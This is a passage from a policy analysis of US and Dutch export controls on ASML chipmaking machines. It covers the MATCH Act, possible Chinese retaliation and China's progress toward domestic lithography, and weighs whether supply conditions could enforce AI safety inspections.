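Under the House text, officials would decide which other machines are chokepoints by asking whether any Chinese company makes a similar tool in large numbers and to a comparable standard. The Senate bill defines a Chinese tool as comparable if chipmakers outside China would be at least as willing to buy it as the market leader's. A government could use the same test to decide when a safety condition no longer gave it any leverage.

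Dassen said a complete servicing ban could reduce ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. JPMorgan expected the bill to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

The Dutch government opposed the bill in November 2026. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). The government prefers to judge licences case by case. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs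 on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that if the bill passes, the government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

The MATCH Act had gained support in Washington after reports of suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia. On December 5 its sponsors were still trying to attach it to the annual defence bill before Congress broke up for the year, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* ("US Congress pushes MATCH Act to widen chip equipment ban"). The Dutch parliament had written to American lawmakers (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), and Prime Minister Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

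The MATCH Act is meant to deny access to equipment, but a safety law could borrow its structure. That law would give allies a deadline to require inspections at the fabs they supply, and the United States would require them directly if an ally did nothing. But as written, the MATCH Act would make safety conditions harder to impose on Chinese fabs. China has more than 300 ASML machines that still need maintenance. If ASML has to stop servicing them whatever their owners do, it can't offer service in return for admitting inspectors.

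### Pax Silica

The Netherlands opposes the bill but is still cooperating with Washington. On June 23, 2026, while in Washington to lobby against the bill, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were already members. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the European Commission joined on the same day. The Dutch cabinet hoped that proving itself a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions were enough.

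Pax Silica brings together the governments of the leading toolmakers and several important buyers, so it could become a forum for agreeing on safety conditions, much as the NSG did for nuclear exports. It could stop a chipmaker from using competition between ASML and Nikon, or between Lam and Tokyo Electron, to get weaker conditions. But its purpose is to reduce its members' reliance on China rather than to make AI safer. The NSG included both superpowers, whereas a group formed against China would have trouble persuading Chinese chipmakers that its inspectors were neutral.

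### Does the leverage lie in Europe or in Washington?

Bruegel argues that Europe should seek "sovereignty through indispensability", meaning control of things that other countries can't do without. This control gives Europe a say in American restrictions on lithography, which work only if the Netherlands cooperates. Europe could also threaten to retaliate if others used their own chokepoints against it. And countries that need European machines have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and well supplied.

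Casteels replies that this confuses Europe with the Netherlands, because export control is a national power and the United States prefers to deal with one government at a time. He also thinks the Netherlands would find it harder to replace American markets and components than the United States would to manage without Dutch consent. The United States can act alone through the FDPR, which has no Dutch equivalent.

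The history supports Casteels up to a point. In 2019, 2023 and 2024 the Dutch tightened their rules after American pressure, but they did not do everything Washington wanted. ASML kept selling and servicing many DUV machines in China, which is why members of Congress wrote the MATCH Act. Even the Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as the best and most sustainable way to align controls. The Dutch government has also shown elsewhere that it can say no. In May 2026 it blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the country's digital login system.

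Casteels gives too little weight to the FDPR's main limit, which is that it can only forbid sales. Washington can use it to stop ASML from selling a machine to a Chinese fab, but not to make ASML sell one to TSMC. If the Dutch government licensed machines for Taiwan only if TSMC admitted inspectors, the United States could not use the FDPR to overturn that condition. Cutting off the light sources from San Diego would stop production of EUV machines for everyone, including Intel, so the United States would have to put pressure on the Netherlands in some other way.

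The American government has many other ways to apply pressure, including tariffs and military cooperation, and an episode in June 2026 revealed a new one. Casteels recounts that the government made Anthropic cut off foreign users from its best models, the decision Boekestijn objected to. Europeans had no access to those models for nearly three weeks, until Washington relented after talks with the company.

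The suspension wasn't retaliation over ASML, and it ended before it could do much lasting damage, but it showed how quickly the United States could act. A Dutch refusal to deliver new machines would reduce chip output only over months or years, while an American order could deprive European companies of their best AI tools overnight. That threat will become more serious as companies rely more on these models to write software and do research. Europe's position would improve in a long dispute, because American chipmakers would be waiting for machines that nobody else makes, but a Dutch government would have to survive the first few months to benefit.

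The Netherlands can obstruct American policy, as Bruegel argues, and could probably insist on conditions that Washington mildly disliked. But Casteels is right that it could not hold out for long on something Washington cared about strongly, at least without firm support from the rest of the EU.

### How China could retaliate

China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in products such as strong magnets and lasers. ASML's machines need such magnets for the motors that move wafers quickly and precisely. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced that foreign companies would also need Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It said it would review exports for use in advanced chips and chipmaking equipment case by case.

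China's October rules were in effect its own version of the FDPR. China suspended them for a year the following month, under a truce with the United States. A short interruption in supply would do limited harm to a company like ASML, because it uses fairly small quantities of rare earths and can keep a stock. A long interruption could stop it from building machines, including those that Chinese chipmakers want to buy.

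The Netherlands has already given way to Chinese pressure on chips. In autumn 2025 the government froze the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because the company was moving know-how to China. A Dutch court removed its chief executive. Nexperia makes its chips in Hamburg but packages them in Dongguan, and China then blocked their export. Carmakers faced shortages within weeks, and after about seven weeks the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

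These were cheap, basic chips for cars, but China could hurt Europe with them because manufacturers couldn't quickly find another supplier. ASML's customers can't easily leave it for the same reason.

ASML could also break Chinese law by obeying another country's. Under rules issued in 2021, the Chinese government can order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and Chinese customers can sue companies that comply anyway. In April 2026 China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies if the MATCH Act became law.

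A safety condition need not provoke the same reaction. If it applied only to EUV machines, it would take nothing from Chinese fabs, which already can't buy them. If it also covered DUV machines and service, China would probably see it as one more American restriction unless fabs in Taiwan and the United States had to admit the same inspectors. The best protection against retaliation would be to offer China something, such as reliable maintenance for fabs that pass inspection. The MATCH Act would rule out that maintenance.

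### Who could bind American AI companies if Washington objected?

Suppose the Dutch government makes TSMC promise to supply AI chips only to designers whose customers accept inspections. Nvidia refuses, and the American government supports it. TSMC risks losing access to new machines for its Taiwan factories if it keeps supplying Nvidia. If it stops, it loses its most important AI customer and angers the country that sells Taiwan its weapons.

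TSMC could avoid the condition by installing new machines in Arizona under the general EU authorisation and keeping its older machines in Taiwan running for as long as it could get them serviced. The United States could forbid Nvidia from showing its records to foreign inspectors. Taiwan's government might tell TSMC to ignore the Dutch condition, since Taiwan needs American protection more than it needs a quick delivery from ASML. A Dutch condition would therefore probably not bind OpenAI or xAI if the US government opposed it.

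The EU can regulate these companies more directly, through their sales in Europe. Under its AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. This approach doesn't depend on the long chain of contracts from the lithography machine to the developer. But a developer can leave the European market, and the Act has little effect on a model that a company trains and uses only internally in California. The US could also respond to a large fine with tariffs.

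American states have some power too. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override those laws.

The American government has the most direct control, so it could most easily make safety conditions work and is also best placed to block them. If it can order Anthropic to cut off foreign users, it can probably find the legal means to demand tests before a large training run or to make American fabs report their output.

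Even without Washington's agreement, other governments could usefully send inspectors to count the AI chips leaving TSMC's fabs, if Taiwan consented. Nvidia and OpenAI would not have to promise anything, though TSMC would have to keep its customers' designs confidential. Washington might still complain, but it would have much less reason to retaliate against a count of chips than against a foreign limit on what American companies may train.

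## Could chipmakers and their governments build around the conditions?

China has been trying to replace ASML for years, although nobody has offered it machines on safety conditions. Its engineers can produce EUV light, but there is no public evidence that they have made a working chip with it. Most forecasters don't expect a commercial Chinese EUV machine before the 2030s. Chipmakers in allied countries would also need many years to replace ASML, and they would have little reason to try unless the conditions made them lose important customers.

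### China's EUV prototype

Most of what outsiders know about the Chinese machine comes from Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Engineers in Shenzhen completed the prototype in early 2025, and it fills most of a factory floor. After failing to make it as compact as ASML's machines, they built it many times larger to get more power.

Former ASML engineers, some of them using false names, did much of the work. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart components from EUV and DUV machines and puts them back together, while a camera films each desk. The project gets parts from old ASML machines and buys others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through companies that hide the real buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

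Pakistan bought centrifuge parts in much the same way in the 1970s, but second-hand parts can supply a prototype more easily than a production line. The optics are the main obstacle. Zeiss takes months to make some of its mirrors, and ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A condition of supply should also cover retired machines, and ASML could require chipmakers to return the parts or destroy the machines in front of inspectors.

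In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines need several hundred watts. South Korean specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) were sceptical. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China might be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said state-backed projects were also under pressure to show results.

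Those are good reasons to discount a company's announcement. They apply less to the Shenzhen machine, which the Chinese government tried to keep secret.

### Chinese immersion machines

China is further along with immersion DUV. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has started producing the machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). By the end of July 2026 it had delivered its first five, and fabs were testing them for 28-nanometre chips (DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)). Names like "28-nanometre" refer to generations of chip technology rather than measurements. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones.

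Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that work reliably over thousands of wafers. China's flagship machine still uses German lenses, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

Even if Aishengna builds the 20 machines it plans for 2027, China will have only about 25 Chinese-made machines. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on the industry, cites an estimate that 350 ASML immersion machines already work there. The Chinese machines would add 7 percent to that number, and less than that to output if they are slower than ASML's.

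Chinese companies have made more progress with other equipment than with lithography machines. The memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted its purchases in 2022. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). In lithography, a study of 2019 to 2024 found that China gained almost no market share. It had only 4 percent of the market even for i-line machines, an older and simpler type (California Insider's *China faces critical chokepoint in advanced chipmaking tools, think tank says*). Lam Research or Tokyo Electron would therefore have less leverage over Chinese buyers than ASML.

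The Chinese government has long favoured domestic equipment. A 2015 plan called for China to make its own immersion DUV machines before 2025 and its own EUV machines before 2030. Officials now reportedly expect chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, with exceptions where no Chinese machine is good enough. Huawei's founder wants about 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028, according to American Affairs.

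### More chips from old ASML machines

For now, China's best way around the controls is to use ASML's own older machines. By 2022, SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips that it made without EUV machines by exposing the most demanding layers several times on immersion DUV machines. Chinese fabs have also upgraded these machines with new wafer stages, sensors and optical parts from unofficial sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*.

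Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 suitable immersion machines in 2024 alone. They cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work. The cost figure is probably for processing a wafer, because such a low yield would be hard to reconcile with a gap of only 40 to 50 percent per working chip. For example, a fab that gets 12 working processors from a wafer with room for 60 needs three and a half times as many wafers as one that gets 42 to produce the same number.

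Even with such a poor yield, Huawei would not need many machines to reach its reported target of 1.6 million processors in 2026. At 12 working processors per wafer, it would need about 133,000 wafers. If each wafer took 100 exposures, and each machine made 275 exposures an hour but ran only half the time, about 11 machines would be enough.

So a shortage of lithography machines is probably not the main thing limiting Huawei at this scale. Fedasiuk and Torres also name memory and packaging as bottlenecks, and put China's total capacity at 1 to 2 percent of the American-led industry's. A safety condition on new immersion machines would come too late to prevent production on Huawei's scale. A condition on service might still have some effect, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides.

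The table separates what Chinese companies have achieved from what they or their government have promised.

| Technology | Demonstrated | Announced or planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete EUV machine | A prototype that produces light | Working chips by 2028; people close to the project think 2030 | Reuters |
| Langdao Silex's EUV light source | 15 watts | Mass production in three to five years | Li |
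| Domestic immersion DUV | Five machines in testing | About 20 more in 2027 | The Straits Times and DIGITIMES |
| 7-nanometre chips on ASML machines | On sale since 2022 | 1.6 million processors for Huawei in 2026 | Fedasiuk and Torres |
| 7-nanometre chips on a Chinese machine | SMIC has run tests | No reliable date | TrendForce |

### How long might China need?

The AI Futures Project based its forecast on how long the industry, and ASML in particular, took to develop the same machines. One method adds the industry's development time to the year China began its own effort. The other matches China's latest machine to an old ASML model and adds the years ASML needed after that model. In both cases the end point is large-scale commercial chipmaking, not the first working chip.

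| Machine | Counting from the start of China's effort | Counting from China's latest machine |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometre chips | 2002 + 30 years, or 2011 + 27: 2032 to 2038 | 2025 + 8 or 11 years: 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV for 5-nanometre chips | 2015 + 23 years, or 2021 + 23: 2038 to 2044 | 2025 + 12 or 14 years: 2037 to 2039 |

The Swiss bank UBS sounds more optimistic about Chinese DUV machines, which it expects to reach high-volume production within two to five years. But Chinese companies could mass-produce a machine for 28-nanometre chips long before they had one good enough for 7-nanometre chips. UBS also thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade.

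The forecast can't be very precise because there is only one company to learn from. China also has advantages that ASML lacked. ASML tried xenon as a source of EUV light before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. The latest phase of China's main chip investment fund has $48 billion to spend, and lithography is one of its stated targets. But Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive chemicals that even China's ordinary DUV machines use, so a Chinese EUV machine might still depend on Japanese chemicals.

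AI could do the most to shorten development. It can already help engineers write the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. AI has improved so quickly that estimates based on development times from before 2020 are probably too long. Engineers would still have to polish mirrors and test machines on real wafers, which AI can speed up much less.

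### Is EUV harder to copy than the centrifuge?

EUV took decades to develop even for companies that could hire openly and buy the best parts. Basic research began in the 1980s. American companies and laboratories formed a consortium in 1997, and ASML joined it in 1999. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008. It shipped a fuller prototype in 2010 and began shipping a machine for mass production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC first used EUV commercially in 2019.

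| | Basic gas centrifuge | EUV machine |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and suppliers | Roughly 100 parts, many of them available from ordinary workshops | More than 100,000 parts; ASML has 5,100 suppliers |
| Know-how that is hard to write down | A few experienced people can carry much of it | Spread among ASML, its suppliers and chipmakers |
| Scale needed to matter | A few thousand machines for about one bomb a year | A few machines for one large AI cluster; hundreds to rival the world's chipmakers |
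| Ease of hiding | A small plant is very hard to find | A laboratory can stay secret; a large fab probably can't |
| Time to useful output | About six years for Pakistan's whole programme | 18 years from ASML's first prototype to commercial chips |

Know-how may be the greatest obstacle. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen team could hardly have copied ASML's machines without people who had worked on them. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that even a complete machine would teach engineers only part of what they need. Engineers could study the machine's components and layout, but they would not get ASML's experience of fitting the parts together, its relationships with suppliers or its ability to maintain the machine.

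The comparison is less reassuring on scale. Suppose China gets an EUV machine working that exposes 40 wafers an hour, a quarter as many as one of ASML's older standard models, and is out of service half the time. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the machine can finish 8,760 wafers a year. At 12 working processors per wafer and two per accelerator, that is enough for more than 52,000 accelerators a year.

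A single bad machine could therefore supply one very large cluster each year, if the fab had everything else it needed. China would need far more machines to compete with TSMC, but a government that only wanted chips for its own AI project could manage with far fewer. The first Chinese EUV machine that reliably makes chips would weaken the conditions considerably, even if it failed commercially.

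A different technology could also replace ASML's, as the centrifuge replaced the enormous American enrichment plants. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator and have reportedly received money for a test site. Even with that light source, a chipmaker would still need the mirrors, the wafer-moving system and the rest of the machine.

### Would allied countries pay for a rival?

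In December 2025 the US Commerce Department reached a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up that wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator and pipe it into ASML's machines. Like the Tsinghua project, this would replace only the light source, but it could eventually give the US government another way to pressure ASML.

Another American start-up, Substrate, is developing X-ray lithography to replace ASML's machines altogether. It had raised $100 million by October 2025 and planned to run its own fabs. It has shown very fine printed patterns but does not seem to have shown that it can mass-produce working chips. The AI Futures Project advises "heavy skepticism" about all these alternatives and considers Substrate more speculative than xLight.

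Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which presses a patterned stamp into a soft film on the wafer and so doesn't need EUV light or Zeiss's mirrors. Canon launched the machine in 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. Canon says it can print lines 14 nanometres wide, fine enough for 5-nanometre chips.

However, a speck of dirt on the stamp can spoil one chip after another, and each new layer is hard to line up with the one below. Memory makers can cope with some defects by building in spare cells, so the method suits memory better than processors. No chipmaker seems to use it to mass-produce advanced AI processors.

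Whether allies paid for a rival would depend largely on how much the conditions cost their chipmakers. TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025. Inspections that cost it $50 million a year would take about 0.04 percent of that, and spending billions to escape them would be foolish. If the conditions made TSMC give up customers who provide a fifth of its revenue, it would lose about $24 billion a year and have a strong reason to look for another supplier.

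TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML to help it finish developing EUV lithography. They could do the same for a competitor, but they would probably have to wait ten years or more for its machines and would need ASML's in the meantime. Pressing the Dutch government to soften the conditions would be cheaper and quicker.

The United States seems the government most likely to pay, because it has the money and already treats chipmaking as a matter of national security. Japan has the strongest industrial base for it, since Nikon and Canon know how to build lithography machines, although both failed to turn EUV into a business. South Korea and Taiwan have leading chipmakers but no comparable lithography company, so they would more likely join someone else's project. If an allied country succeeded, its government could impose the same safety conditions as the Dutch. The European governments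 behind Urenco did this with nuclear safeguards.

### Do controls speed up substitution?

ASML has warned that tighter American controls would help its Chinese competitors. The warning suits its commercial interest, but it is plausible. A new lithography company needs a good fab to run its machines on real wafers and report what goes wrong, and fabs don't want to do this while they can buy from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine" in its fab. If a government cuts off the supply of ASML's machines, the fabs have to work with Chinese suppliers, which then get customers and experience they could not have won in open competition.

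Gregory Allen argues in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that China would have tried to replace foreign suppliers even without export controls. China set targets for domestic chipmaking equipment in 2015, three years before the United States began its recent series of chip controls. China also came to dominate the solar panel industry, where the United States imposed no export controls.

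Allen compiled research spending figures for eight listed Chinese equipment companies. Their spending grew very quickly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly in the last two years he examined. He thinks growth may have slowed partly because the 2022 and 2023 rules cut these companies off from foreign engineers and components. Another possible reason he gives is that Chinese fabs had stockpiled so much foreign equipment that they needed less from domestic suppliers.

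Allen shows convincingly that the controls did not create China's ambition for self-sufficiency, but they may still have affected its pace. He accepts that the 2018 controls on the Chinese company ZTE made a great impression on China's leaders and increased their desire for self-sufficiency. The effect of controls seems to depend on how good the Chinese product already is. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning equipment sold much more after the controls, because fabs had something usable to switch to. In lithography, fabs had very little to switch to, so the controls mostly held them back. Reuters' sources inside the Chinese effort said the restrictions had slowed it for years.

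### Would conditions provoke less of it than a ban?

A chipmaker that can meet the conditions should have less reason to look for another supplier. SMEE, a Chinese lithography company founded in 2002, has sold almost none of its most advanced machines, while Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's DUV sales in 2024. But many of those buyers were stockpiling because they expected a ban, so their purchases don't show that they felt secure about their supply.

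Governments are harder to satisfy than chipmakers. Allen thinks no American policy could persuade China to give up its plans. If the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, Allen argues, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. India similarly bought an American supercomputer under strict conditions and still paid for its own PARAM supercomputers.

Even so, conditional sales could slow a government's programme by depriving it of willing customers. If SMIC could buy EUV machines in return for admitting inspectors, it would have little interest in spending years fixing the faults in a Chinese one. Its government could order it to, but SMIC would probably give the work less attention than if its survival depended on the Chinese machine. The supplier would have to weigh this benefit against the risk of giving China working EUV machines to study.

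Buyers also react to what they fear a supplier will do. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain. A safety condition backed by a threat to stop service could cause the same fear if the buyer thought officials might use it as an excuse to stop service for other reasons.

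In an invented example, a chipmaker would lose $50 billion if its supplier cut it off, and could avoid most of that loss by spending $2 billion a year on developing a rival supplier. If it sees a 10 percent chance of a cut-off each year, its expected loss is $5 billion a year, so developing the rival is worth the money. If clear rules and independent inspectors reduce the chance to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to $500 million a year, which is less than the rival would cost.

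No supplier of chipmaking machines has tried safety conditions, so there is no direct evidence on whether they would have this effect. The nearest case is the American "validated end-user" programme for Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China. Both companies accepted its terms, but they were from an allied country and had no particular wish to switch to Chinese suppliers. The United States has since decided to end the arrangement, which gives other chipmakers a reason to doubt that a similar offer would last.

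A supplier that imposed conditions should watch what its customers do with competing machines. The AI Futures Project considers chipmakers' willingness to use Chinese lithography machines a much better sign of progress than any announcement. Similarly, TSMC buying one of Canon's machines for research would mean little, but using it to make chips for paying customers would suggest that it was preparing to do without ASML.
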